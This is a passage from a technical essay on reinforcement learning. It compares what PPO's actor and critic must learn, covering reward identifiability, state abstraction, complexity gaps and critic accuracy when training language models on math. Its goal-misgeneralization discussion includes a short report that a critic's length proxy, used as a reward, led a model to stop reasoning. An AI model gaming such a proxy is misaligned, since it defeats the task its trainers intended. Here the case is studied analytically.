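PPO's critic learns *V*, which can't determine more about the reward than *Q* does. Averaging the equation for *Q* over the current policy's actions gives

$$r_\pi(s) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[V(s')]$$

Here *r*_π(*s*) is the average reward for one step from *s* under the current policy. *V* determines only this average for each state, because any two reward functions with the same averages have the same *V*.

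If the policy always goes right, *V* determines only the rewards for moving right. In cell 3 that reward is 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0, and in cell 5 it is 10. If the reward for moving left from cell 3 were 100, the critic of an agent that always goes right would be just as accurate, even though going right would be a terrible policy. If we also know that going right is optimal, the reward for moving left from cell 3 can be anything up to 1.539, the action gap.

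If the policy goes right 80% of the time, *V* determines a weighted average of the rewards for moving right and left. In cell 3 that average is 0, which fits a reward of 0 for both moves, but also +1 for moving right and −4 for moving left.

The advantage function has the opposite limitation. It determines how much better one action is than another in the same state, but shaping can raise or lower each state's value without changing the advantages. Neither function determines the other, and their sum is *Q*. Shaping the corridor with −10 changes *V* but not *A*, while the fine for moving left changes *A* but not the *V* of an agent that always goes right.

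The corridor has ten average rewards, one for each of two actions in five cells. *V* supplies five numbers and *A* supplies the other five, because the advantages in each cell must average to zero under the policy. With 15 actions, *V* would supply one number per state and *A* would supply 14. By this count, an exact *V* constrains the reward less than an exact *A* does. The actor looks less constrained than the critic only because all it needs from *A* is which action has the highest advantage in each state.

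Even a complete record of the actor's probabilities leaves the critic's values open. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), proved this for agents that also earn a bonus for entropy, meaning for keeping their choices random. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and any function *v* whatever. Exactly one reward, as a function of state and action, makes that policy optimal and *v* its value function. When the bonus has weight 1, the reward is

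$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same formula for tasks with a time limit. If *v* is zero everywhere and the policy goes right 80% of the time, the reward is −0.22 for moving right and −1.61 for moving left, so the agent earns more for the move it already makes more often. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that more data wouldn't help to choose between the possible reward functions, because they all produce the same behavior.

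The critic determines the most about the reward when the reward depends only on the current state, for example when an agent is rewarded for each step it spends on a certain square. All actions in a state then give the same reward, so *r*_π(*s*) is the reward itself. Skalse and colleagues note that the value function of a known policy determines such a reward completely. With the entropy bonus, the policy can at best determine it up to an added constant, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* shows that even this requires a condition on how actions lead from state to state.

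PPO subtracts each state's estimated value before it updates the actor. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) showed that the one-step prediction error δ equals the reward shaped with Φ = *V*. If *V* is exact, the value function under this shaped reward is zero in every state. In the corridor, with the optimal *V*, the shaped reward would be 0 for every move right and 0.9 × 7.29 − 8.1 = −1.539 for a move left from cell 3.

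If the designers had used that reward from the start, the best policy would be the same. Once the agent had learned that policy, a perfect critic could output zero everywhere without using any information from the scene. The critic therefore needs the distance to the coin partly because of how the designers chose to write the reward. Every task has equivalent rewards under which the optimal policy's critic has nothing to represent.

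### Three rewards that all favor going right

Consider three rewards for the corridor. The coin reward pays 10 for reaching the coin in cell 6. The step penalty charges 1 for every move, including the last, until the agent exits at cell 6. The wall reward pays 10 for touching the end wall, which the agent does on arriving in cell 6. An agent that always goes right has these values:

| Cell | *V*, coin reward | *V*, step penalty | *V*, wall reward |
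|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.561 | −4.0951 | 6.561 |
| 2 | 7.29 | −3.439 | 7.29 |
| 3 | 8.1 | −2.71 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 9 | −1.9 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 | −1 | 10 |

Going right is optimal in every cell under all three rewards. The critic's values distinguish the coin reward from the step penalty because they are positive under the coin reward and negative under the step penalty.

But the difference doesn't affect how to behave in the corridor. The step penalty is the coin reward multiplied by 0.9 and then shaped with a potential of 10 in cells 1 to 5. The last move gets a reward of 9 − 10 = −1, and every other move gets 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. The two rewards therefore rank all possible policies in the same order, by Skalse and Abate's theorem. The advantages under the step penalty are simply 0.9 times those under the coin reward. An *e*^(β*A*) actor with β = 1 would go right from cell 3 with a probability of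 82.3% under the coin reward and 80.0% under the step penalty. Raising β to 1.11 under the step penalty would remove that difference.

The coin reward and the wall reward are equal for every move that is possible in training, so *Q*, *V*, *A* and the optimal policy are the same for both. The rewards differ only when the coin and the wall are apart, as when somebody moves the coin to cell 2, and this never happens in the training corridors. That difference is the one that matters for goal misgeneralization, and a perfect critic can't detect it any better than a perfect actor can.

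A small change to the training corridors would give the critic more information about the goal than the actor gets. Suppose the coin stays in cell 6 but collecting it no longer ends the game, and the wall is one cell farther back, so the game ends when the agent reaches cell 7 and touches the wall. From cell 5, *V* is now 10 under the coin reward and 9 under the wall reward, but going right is still the best action in cells 1 to 5 under both, so in those cells only the critic's correct output depends on which reward is used.

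### States that training never reaches

The theorems about *Q*, *V* and *A* assume that the function is known in every state, and for *Q* and *A* also for every action, but training covers only the states that the agent visits. Skalse and colleagues also studied the case where one sees only the paths that a policy produces. If the policy gives every action some probability, the rewards for unreachable transitions can also take any value. If the policy is optimal, rewards are almost unconstrained in every state it doesn't visit. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends results of this kind to continuous states and actions, where the reward can change freely on any events that have zero probability under the policy.

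Suppose the agent always starts in cell 3 and goes right. It never sees cells 1 and 2, so cell 1 could hold a prize of 1,000. Going right would still be optimal if moving left from cell 3 carried a large enough penalty. The critic would also fit this reward, because its training data would include no returns from cells 1 and 2. Early in training, a PPO agent does visit such cells, which constrains both networks somewhat, but it still never sees scenes that the training levels don't contain.

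In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) asked what a typical reward function that fits a policy looks like. The set of such functions is unbounded, so the answer depends on the measure chosen. They showed that drawing every reward uniformly between −1 and 1 can make some policies more likely to be optimal than others, so they built a measure that treats all deterministic policies equally. Under this measure, averaging the reward functions that fit a policy and rescaling the result gives 1 for the policy's action in each visited state and 0 for any other action there.

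In one simulation, an expert moved right across a grid for a few steps and stopped. Lazzati and Metelli then reversed the arrow actions, so that the action for right moved the agent left. An agent that planned with the average reward tended to repeat the expert's actions, even though they now moved it the other way. If we know an actor only by its behavior, the goal of taking the action called "right" explains that behavior as well as the goal of reaching any destination.

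A change in the environment's dynamics can separate rewards that were equivalent before, even if the agent has visited every state. In the slippery cell, the two rewards for moving right both average 8 when the agent slips 20% of the time, but they average 5 and 12.5 when it slips half the time. Skalse and Abate measured the difference between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. They proved that after any change in the dynamics, however slight, some rewards that fitted the same policy are at the maximum distance of 1 from each other. A perfect critic has the same weakness, because S′-redistribution doesn't change *Q*, and *V* follows from *Q*. The result describes the worst case and requires rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, S′-redistribution isn't possible.

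A change in the discount factor affects the actor and critic differently. In the corridor shaped with −10, each move inside gives a reward of 1 and the last move gives 20. At γ = 0.9, pacing back and forth forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and going straight to the coin is worth at least 16.561, so the best policy is the same as under the plain coin reward. If γ rises to 0.99 and the rewards stay the same, pacing is worth 100 and taking the coin from cell 5 is worth 20, so the best policy is never to take the coin. The optimal policy and its advantages at γ = 0.9 are identical for the shaped and plain rewards, but the critic's value in cell 3 is 18.1 for the shaped reward and 8.1 for the plain one. The level of the return therefore distinguishes the plain reward from the shaped one, which would lead the agent to avoid the coin at γ = 0.99, even though that level is irrelevant to behavior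 in the original corridor.

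## Which features can a policy ignore that a value function needs?

In the corridor, the actor can go right without using any features of the state, but the critic needs the distance to the coin. A state abstraction treats several states as one by ignoring some of their features. Researchers study abstractions mainly to speed up learning, but their results also indicate which features a correct value function needs and a correct policy can ignore.

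### From the full model to the best action

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, reviewed earlier proposals and defined five general kinds of abstraction. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a task with states, actions and rewards.) In a companion paper, Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarized how each kind affects Q-learning. This common method learns the optimal *Q* by repeatedly moving its estimate toward the reward plus the best estimate for the next state:

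$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

| What merged states must have in common | Does Q-learning still find an optimal policy? |
|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | Yes |
| *Q* under every policy | Yes |
| Optimal *Q* | Yes |
| A best action and its value | Yes, though the estimates may never settle |
| A best action | Not always |

The first condition is the strictest. As *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) defines it, two states can merge only if, for every action *a* and every group *G* of merged states,

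$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s' \in G} T(s'|s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in G} T(s'|s_2,a)$$

where *T* is the probability of moving to *s*′. Each later condition follows from the one above it. If two states have matching rewards and transitions, they have the same *Q* under any policy that treats merged states alike, including an optimal one. If they have the same optimal *Q*, they also have the same best action, and it is worth the same in both. So each step down the table allows at least as much merging as the step before, and the last row contains all that a policy needs.

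Walsh and colleagues illustrated the last three rows with a small grid world. A state has four variables: the position, *X* and *Y*, and two numbers called Color and Counter, which run from 0 to *d* − 1. Besides moving, the agent can raise Counter by 1, which always costs 1, or raise Color by 1, which costs one more than the current Color. (Either number returns to 0 after *d* − 1.)

The optimal *Q* depends on Color, *Y* and *X*, but not on Counter, which affects no reward. Color matters because it sets the penalty for one action, raising Color. That action is never the best one, so the best action and its value depend only on *Y* and *X*. Which action is best depends only on *X*, though *Y* still affects the return the agent can expect.

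If *d* is 10, each grid square corresponds to 100 states. An agent that learns the optimal *Q* has to distinguish 10 of them, while an agent that learns the best action and its value can treat all 100 as one.

PPO's critic learns *V*, so once the actor plays optimally, the critic needs *X* and *Y*, while the actor needs only *X*. Earlier in training, the critic also needs Color, and it does so until the actor stops raising Color. If the actor still raises Color 10% of the time, for example, each extra unit of Color lowers the expected reward for the next step by 0.1.

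The corridor is a more extreme case. The last kind of abstraction merges all five cells into one, while an abstraction that also preserves the value of the best action can't merge any.

These results concern only what a function can ignore. A trained actor that sees *Y* on its screen may still use it.

### Policy irrelevance

Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, had already studied the loosest kind of abstraction. They divided the state variables into a set *X* that the agent keeps and a set *Y* that it might drop. They called *Y* policy irrelevant in a state *s* if one action is best there whatever the value of *Y*:

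$$\exists a\ \ \forall s' \text{ that agree with } s \text{ on } X\ \ \forall a': \quad Q^*(s',a) \ge Q^*(s',a')$$

The experiment tested the idea on a simulated taxi in a 5-by-5 grid. The taxi has to pick up a passenger at one of four landmarks and drive to the landmark that is the passenger's destination. Each step gives a reward of -1, and a delivery gives a reward of 20. The best move doesn't depend on the destination until the passenger is on board.

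Jong and Stone got a program to discover this from experience. They trained 25 Q-learning agents independently. At states along 20 sample trips, they then tested whether the same action came out best for every destination. A simple rule-learning program inferred from the results that the destination matters only when the passenger is in the taxi.

A critic needs the destination from the start. Each step gives a reward of -1 and a longer ride takes more steps, so the expected return depends on the destination even while the taxi is still on its way to the passenger.

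Jong and Stone also point out that if a state contains two copies of a variable the policy needs, each copy is policy irrelevant given the other, but the policy can't ignore both. The distances to the coin and to the wall are such a pair for the corridor's critic, and the theory of abstraction doesn't determine which one the critic will keep.

### Learning a policy without the feature

An agent may need a variable to learn to act optimally even if it can act optimally without it. Jong and Stone, who credit the point to Andrew McCallum, demonstrated it with a task of four states and two actions. The agent starts at *X* = 0, moves to *X* = 1, and then makes a second move that ends the episode. There is no discounting. At *X* = 1, the variable *Y* distinguishes a rich state from a poor one.

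| State | Solid | Dashed |
|---|---|---|
| *X* = 0, either *Y* | Pays 0, leads to the rich state | Pays 1, leads to the poor state |
| *X* = 1, rich | Pays 3 | Pays 3 |
| *X* = 1, poor | Pays 0 | Pays 1 |

At *X* = 0, solid is worth 0 + 3 = 3 and dashed is worth 1 + 1 = 2, so solid is best. At *X* = 1, dashed is best in the poor state and ties for best in the rich one. So the policy "solid at *X* = 0, dashed at *X* = 1" is optimal without using *Y*.

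A Q-learning agent that sees only *X* treats the rich and poor states as one, so its estimates there are averages over its visits. If half of those visits are to the rich state, it learns that dashed is worth (3 + 1)/2 = 2 at *X* = 1 and solid is worth (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. At *X* = 0, it then learns that solid is worth 0 + 2 = 2 and dashed is worth 1 + 2 = 3, which is the wrong order. A different mix of visits would change these numbers, but dashed would still be valued 1 higher at *X* = 0, because the agent uses the same next-state value for both actions and dashed gives 1 more in immediate reward. The agent therefore gets 2 per episode instead of 3, however much experience it has.

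Such failures aren't inevitable. If a Q-learning agent treats all five cells of the corridor as one, and a fifth of its rightward moves start in cell 5, it learns values of 7.14 for right and 6.43 for left, so it correctly goes right.

Walsh and colleagues add that policy search may still work where Q-learning fails. Policy search looks for a good policy directly by comparing the returns of different policies. The four-state task has four fixed policies that use only *X*. The two that start with solid earn 3. Starting with dashed earns 2 if the second move is also dashed and 1 if it is solid. Any method that compares these totals will learn to start with solid, because it does not need to assign a value to the merged state.

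### When the advantages come from a critic

A PPO actor is somewhere in between. It adjusts its policy directly, but it learns from advantages that a critic helps to estimate. Suppose the critic in the four-state task sees only *X*, and outputs *v* at *X* = 0 and *m* at *X* = 1. If the agent plays dashed on the second move, generalized advantage estimation gives these advantages for the first move:

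$$\hat{A}(\text{solid}) = (0 + m - v) + \lambda(3 - m)$$
$$\hat{A}(\text{dashed}) = (1 + m - v) + \lambda(1 - m)$$

Solid's lead is the difference between them, 2λ − 1, which depends only on λ because the critic's outputs cancel. The lead rises from −1 at λ = 0, where the actor learns the same wrong order as Q-learning, to the true gap of +1 at λ = 1. The actor learns the right order whenever λ is above 0.5, and at the common setting of 0.95 the lead is 0.9.

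A longer delay makes the problem worse. Suppose the final reward comes *k* steps after the first move, and the critic can't tell the two branches apart in between. Solid's lead is then 2λ^*k* − 1. At λ = 0.95, this is positive for *k* = 13 but negative for *k* = 14, so with a delay of 14 steps or more, the actor learns to take the immediate reward of 1.

Giving the critic *Y* as an input solves the problem. The critic then learns that the rich state is worth 3 and the poor state is worth 1, so solid's lead is exactly 1 for any λ and any delay. The actor can still ignore *Y* and learn its simple policy, because the critic has already accounted for *Y* in the advantages. So the fact that an actor relies on few features is not evidence that its critic does too.

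Jong and Stone's own remedy uses a similar division. The agent can call sub-policies that ignore a variable. When a sub-policy stops, it receives a bonus equal to the value that the main agent, which sees every variable, assigns to the state reached. On 10-by-10 versions of the taxi task, agents with these sub-policies found an optimal policy much faster than agents without them.

### Values that are harder to compute

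A policy can also be simpler than a value function because it requires less computation. Feng and Zhong, whose tasks built around logic circuits came up earlier, measured this with complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them:

- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve in a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. A gate can have any number of inputs, and the number of gates can grow only polynomially with the length of the input.
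- TC⁰ also allows gates that output the majority value of their inputs. A neural network with a fixed number of layers, polynomial width and limited numerical precision can't compute anything outside this class.
- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The P-complete problems are the hardest of these. Researchers widely believe that splitting the work among many processors can't speed them up much, because some steps have to wait for others.
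- NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class.

In the circuit task, the state contains the circuit's plan and a list of its nodes' values, each marked 0, 1 or unknown. An action fills in one node's value, but only if the values of its inputs are already known. Suppose the agent has time to fill in every node and receives a reward of 1 at the end if the last node's value is 1.

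One optimal policy is to choose the lowest-numbered node that is still unknown and has all its inputs on the list. An AC⁰ circuit can compute this policy because it can check all the nodes at once, and each check involves only that node and at most two others. The policy always completes the given circuit, so it earns the reward whenever the output is 1, and no policy can earn anything otherwise.

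For example, suppose node 1 is a constant 1, node 2 is a constant 0, node 3 is NOT node 2, and node 4 is node 1 AND node 3. The policy fills in 1, 0, 1 and 1, and earns the reward. If node 2 is a constant 1 instead, the policy takes the same actions, but nodes 3 and 4 are now 0, so it earns nothing.

The policy must account for which values are on the list, but it can ignore what those values are and whether a two-input gate is an AND or an OR. The critic needs both, because the value of the starting state is the circuit's output, and computing the output of an arbitrary circuit is P-complete. In effect, the environment does this calculation for the actor, one gate per step. The critic's prediction also gets easier as the episode goes on, and by the end it only has to read the last value.

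This example complicates the argument about proxies. The actor's simple rule works on every circuit, including ones unlike those in training, so it isn't a proxy. A critic whose network is too shallow to evaluate the circuits can reduce its error only by using features that correlate with the output. For instance, if 70% of the training circuits that end in an OR gate output 1, the critic might learn to predict 0.7 for them, which would be wrong on a different mix of circuits. A demanding target excludes proxies only if the network can represent the true function. Otherwise, the target can lead the critic to learn a proxy that the actor doesn't need.

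The theorem assumes that TC⁰ and P differ, and it also covers only the worst case. A network that is wrong about some circuits could still have a small average error on the circuits that come up in training.

In one of Feng and Zhong's tasks where the policy is as hard to compute as the value, the state contains a logical formula made of clauses such as "*u*₁ or not *u*₂ or *u*₃". On the first move, the agent can give up and earn 0.5. Otherwise it sets the variables one at a time, and earns 1 if every clause is true and 0 if not. Continuing is the best first move exactly when some setting of the variables makes every clause true. Deciding whether such a setting exists is NP-complete, so computing the optimal policy is too. Computing the optimal value is also NP-complete, because continuing is worth 1 if such a setting exists and 0 otherwise.

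A policy can ignore a hard-to-compute quantity when no choice depends on it. If the circuit task also let the agent give up on the first move for a reward of 0.5, the best first move would depend on the circuit's output, and the policy would become as hard to compute as the value.

Feng and Zhong point out that a circuit can get the best action from the optimal *Q* by comparing all the actions in pairs. So, apart from the computation those comparisons take, the optimal *Q* is never easier to compute than the optimal policy. This doesn't hold for *V*, and a critic that learns only *V* sometimes has less to compute than the actor.

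*On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) gives an example that doesn't depend on any conjecture. The state is a row of bits, each action flips two of them, and the agent earns a reward whenever all the bits are 0. Flipping two bits never changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so the agent can reach the reward only if that number is even. The optimal value therefore reveals whether the number is even, and no circuit in AC⁰ can compute this for rows of every length. A good policy only has to find two 1s and flip them. But the gap matters little for neural networks, because a network with one wide hidden layer can tell odd from even.

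### Counting linear pieces

Dong, Luo and Ma (2020), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured complexity differently, by counting the straight pieces in a function of the state, which in their tasks is a number between 0 and 1. Networks of ReLU units, which output the larger of their input and zero, compute functions made of straight pieces. A function with more pieces needs a wider or deeper network.

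With two actions, a policy that always takes the action with the higher *Q* has at most twice as many pieces as *Q*. On any stretch where each action's *Q* is a straight line, the two lines cross at most once, so the best action changes at most once. The policy's number of pieces doesn't limit *Q*'s, because *Q* can have any number of pieces while the same action remains the best. In one of Dong and colleagues' randomly generated tasks, the optimal policy had 765 pieces and the optimal *Q* had about 40,000.

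They also built a task in which both functions are extremely complex. Each state is written as a binary fraction, such as 0.10110. The reward is 1 if the first digit is 1. Action 0 then deletes that digit and shifts the rest one place left. Action 1 does the same, but also adds 1 in the *H*-th place and slightly reduces the reward. *H* is 1/(1 − γ), roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter.

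If *H* is 4, the state 0.10110 becomes 0.0110 under action 0 and 0.0111 under action 1. Action 1 is better because the new 1 will reach the front in a few steps and give the agent a reward. In general, the agent should take action 1 when digit *H* + 1 is 0, and action 0 when that digit is 1.

As a function of the state, this policy has 2^(*H*+1) pieces, or 2,048 when γ is 0.9. The optimal value function is a fractal, jagged at every scale. Dong and colleagues proved that any policy earning at least 92% of the best possible return needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with *H*. A network with a fixed number of layers would have to be exponentially wide to represent such a policy or a *Q* good enough to produce one.

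The count depends on how the state is presented to the network. If the network received the binary digits as separate inputs, the actor would need only digit *H* + 1, while the critic would need every digit because the optimal value is a weighted sum of them all. Most digits are irrelevant to the actor for the same reason as the destination in the taxi task. The first *H* digits represent rewards the agent is already due to receive, and it has no reason to interfere with them, so they affect its return but not its best action.

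### How common are these gaps?

The constructed tasks prove that a policy can be far simpler than its value function. They don't indicate how often it is.

Dong and colleagues generated random tasks in which the rule that moves the agent from one state to the next had only a few pieces, and the agent looked ten steps ahead. Among 1,000 tasks generated with little structure, 8.6% had an optimal policy with more than 100 pieces. When the rules zigzagged more, 68.7% had an optimal policy with more than 1,000 pieces. So complicated policies aren't confined to specially built examples. But these percentages show how complicated the policies are relative to the rules of the task, not relative to value functions, and the figures of 765 and 40,000 come from a single task.

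In more realistic tasks, including a simulated humanoid and a robot hand that turns a cube, Dong and colleagues found no optimal *Q* that seemed too complex for a large enough network to approximate. They inferred this because trained networks matched the best known performance. That is weak evidence that the networks' values were accurate, because an agent only needs to rank actions well to perform well.

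Feng and Zhong's robot experiments, in which networks fitted a policy more closely than its *Q*, are more direct evidence. But the fitted networks had only 16 or 32 units per layer, while the actor that supplied the policy had 256, so the results are about rough approximations by small networks. Feng and Zhong leave open which kinds of task have which gaps.

The pattern in the taxi task is probably more common than the extreme gaps in the constructed tasks, because many features affect an agent's return without affecting its next move. But a critic that needs such a feature can get it from a source the designers didn't intend. If the color of the passenger's coat always matched the destination in training, the critic could use the coat to predict the return, and the actor could use it to choose the route once the passenger was on board.

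## When does the actor need more than the critic?

So far, the critic has mostly been the one that needs more features. Two states are enough to reverse that.

### Two states with the same value

Take cell 4 of the corridor, where the coin is two moves to the right, and its mirror image, where the coin is two moves to the left. If the agent plays optimally after its first move, the values are:

| State | *V* | *Q*(left) | *Q*(right) |
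|---|---|---|---|
| Coin on the right | 9 | 7.29 | 9 |
| Coin on the left | 9 | 9 | 7.29 |

A critic that outputs 9 whatever it observes is exactly right in both states. The actor needs one bit of information, namely which side the coin is on. If it always goes right, it earns 9 in the first state and nothing in the second.

This can happen because PPO's critic learns *V*. For an optimal agent,

$$V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$$

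so *V* keeps the size of the largest entry in each row but not which action it belongs to. A critic that learned *Q* would have to output 7.29 and 9 in the right order, which it couldn't do without knowing the side. States that share the optimal *Q* also share a best action, as the list of state abstractions implied, but states that share only *V* may not.

The critic can ignore the side here only because the actor uses it. If the actor always went right, the two states would be worth 9 and 0, and the critic would need the side to predict the return.

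### The assembly line

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) gives an example in which the actor and the critic each need something the other can ignore. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line. It sees the specifications, the parts on the line and the part up for inspection, and accepts or rejects that part. A correct decision earns a higher reward than a mistake. The episode ends after the last part, or earlier if the agent accepts a defective one. Levels differ in their specifications and the number and order of parts.

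Garcin and colleagues then consider the most compressed summary of the observation that still lets each network reach its lowest possible loss. The actor's summary has two values, one for "accept" and one for "reject". The critic's summary has one value for each possible return. An optimal agent never makes a mistake, so its return depends only on how many parts remain. If a correct decision gives a reward of 1, a mistake gives 0 and γ is 0.9, the return is 1 with one part left, 1.9 with two and 2.71 with three.

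The critic's summary, the number of parts remaining, doesn't show whether the next part is defective, so a policy that relies on it alone can't be optimal. According to Garcin and colleagues, the best such a policy could do is reject everything, which avoids ending the episode early. Whether that is best depends on the defect rate. With three parts left and 20% of parts defective, rejecting everything earns 0.54 on average and accepting everything earns 1.79. With 60% defective, rejecting everything earns more, 1.63 against 0.60. Both policies fall well short of the optimal 2.71.

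A critic that estimates *Q* would need both features. With three parts left and a good part up for inspection, accepting is worth 2.71 and rejecting is worth 1.71. If the part is defective, accepting is worth 0 and rejecting is worth 2.71.

| Task, with optimal play | Actor needs | Critic of *V* needs | Critic of *Q* needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, coin always on the right | Nothing | Distance to the coin | Distance to the coin |
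| Cell 4 and its mirror image | Side of the coin | Nothing | Side of the coin |
| Assembly line | Whether the part is defective | Number of parts left | Both |

When Garcin and colleagues trained agents with separate networks, the actor's and critic's features did specialize in different information.

An actor, like the taxi's critic, can get a feature it needs from the wrong source. Garcin and colleagues describe an actor that has memorized its training levels. It infers from three objects on the line that it is in level 1, where the triangle is the part to reject. An actor might learn this shortcut because it has to know which parts are defective, while a critic that needs only the count has no use for it. Similarly, the actor in the two-state example could follow a painted arrow that a constant critic would ignore. The actor, not the critic, would then rely on a proxy, as the conjecture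 predicts. But it would do so because its task requires more information than the critic's, which is the opposite of the reason given in premise 3.

### When the size of the advantage matters

"Put the best action first" can also be too weak a description of what training asks of the actor. PPO implementations often add an entropy bonus to keep the agent exploring, and the version that Garcin and colleagues used has one. In a single state, with the advantages held fixed, the actor then maximizes

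$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)A(s,a) - \tau\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$$

where τ, the temperature, sets the weight of the bonus. The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the maximum the derivative with respect to each of them is the same constant. This means that *A*(*s*,*a*) − τ log π(*a*|*s*) is the same for every action, which gives

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{A(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{A(s,b)/\tau}}$$

This has the same *e*^(β*A*) form as the model of imperfect choice described earlier, with β = 1/τ. In a longer task, the advantages change as the policy changes, and the formula describes the point where both stop changing.

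Suppose that in each of two states, the agent moves left or right once and the episode ends. Moving right pays 10 in both states. Moving left pays 9 in the first and 5 in the second. Right ranks above left in both states, so the actor can rank the actions correctly without distinguishing the states. But with τ = 1, the ideal probability of moving right is 73% in the first state and 99.3% in the second, so the actor has to distinguish them.

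The bonus turns the actor's inequalities into equations. The difference between two actions' scores must now equal the difference between their advantages, divided by τ, so only a constant added to all the scores in a state is still free. With more than two actions, the actor has to satisfy more equations per state than a critic of *V* does.

How much these equations matter depends on the temperature. At τ = 0.01, a common setting, the ideal probability of moving left in the first state is about *e*^(−100), so an actor that always goes right loses almost nothing. Many implementations also rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1, so an advantage's effect depends on its size relative to the others in the batch. For most PPO agents, then, ranking is a good description of what the actor must learn wherever one action is clearly better. This stops being true where the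 differences between actions are small compared with the temperature, because the ideal policy there is close to random and ranking hardly matters.

### Does a good prediction bring a good ranking?

An exact *Q* ranks actions perfectly, but no trained critic is exact. Weaver and Baxter's examples showed that a critic's predictions can become more accurate while its ranking of actions gets worse. The best recent evidence on how often better prediction comes without better ranking is from the training of large language models.

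A language model writes its response in small pieces of text called tokens. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action adds a token or, in a coarser description, a step of reasoning. In math training, the only reward usually comes at the end, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no discounting, so *V* is the probability that the model will answer correctly. Because the next state is just the old text with the new step appended, even a critic of *V* can rank candidate steps by comparing the values of the texts that result from appending each one. Researchers can also estimate the true value of any state by having the model finish the response many times.

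In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) ran this test on a 7-billion-parameter model learning to solve competition math problems. They sampled five possible next steps from the same state and estimated the true value of each from 256 completions. For most of training, the PPO critic picked the best step about 20% of the time, close to chance. It was still a good predictor by the usual standards. PPO's critics explained 70% to 90% of the variance in values across their tasks, and this critic eventually came within 0.05 of the true value 65% of the time.

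A critic can predict well and rank badly if most of the variation in value is between problems. Suppose the model solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and each candidate step raises or lowers its chances by 5 percentage points. A critic that only recognizes a problem's difficulty outputs 0.9 or 0.1. It explains 98.5% of the variance, and every prediction is within 0.05 of the true value. But it can't rank the candidates from a state, because it has learned only the state's offset *b*(*s*), which is the same for all of them.

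Some of the critic's failures may come from near-ties between candidate steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps barely change the chance of success, and an estimate from 256 completions has a standard error of up to 3 percentage points. Their method replaces the critic with an average over a few fresh completions (nine by default). It still picked the best step with high accuracy throughout training, so the candidates must often have differed enough to tell apart.

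*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares a standard critic, which outputs its estimate in a single pass, with one that writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. The table shows how often each picked the best candidate.

| Candidates | Chance | Standard critic | Critic that reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
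| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The standard critic did slightly better than chance. The critic that reasons first also predicted values better, with a mean squared error 20% lower on familiar problems and 52% lower on harder ones, so prediction and ranking improved together in this comparison. Increasing the standard critic's size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters hardly improved its accuracy. Shan and colleagues attribute this partly to the limit on fixed-depth networks that Feng and Zhong also rely on.

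A critic's ranking also improves as it sees more of the response. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a PPO critic scores a correct response above an incorrect one. When the responses could come from different problems, the critic did so 95.8% of the time after 256 tokens, largely because it recognized which problems were hard. When it ranked attempts at the same problem, its accuracy started near chance and reached 84% after 4,096 tokens. Over nine checkpoints of one training run, its accuracy on attempts at the same problem rose from 76.5% to 84.2%, and this accuracy correlated strongly (0.91) with the variance it explained. This is the best evidence that a better predictor is a better ranker, but both measures could have risen with training time. Ranking long attempts is also easier than choosing the next step, because the critic can read how each attempt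 turned out.

Having to predict returns didn't keep the same critic from relying partly on a proxy, the length of the response. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, it gave lower scores to longer ones. Long responses are wrong more often, so length helps to predict the return, much as the doctors' ink helped the skin-cancer classifier. When the researchers used the critic's raw final score as the reward, the model learned to stop reasoning.

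### Losing track within a response

Critics also have trouble detecting where a response goes wrong. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a response that moves from a correct step to the false claim that an equation has only one solution. The estimated chance of success fell by 99 percentage points, but the critic's prediction rose by almost 4. Over a whole training run, the critic's accuracy at judging whether the value had gone up or down fell from 50.3% to 45.9%, where guessing would give 50%. This test compares successive points in one response, whereas the best-of-five test compares rival steps from one state.

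*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar case, in which the critic's value didn't fall at the error that later led to a contradiction.

Part of the cause may be the critic's loss itself. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, point out that every token in a response has the same target, the final reward *R*. Writing *v*ₜ for the critic's output at token *t* and *v̄* for the average over all *T* tokens, the loss on one response splits in two:

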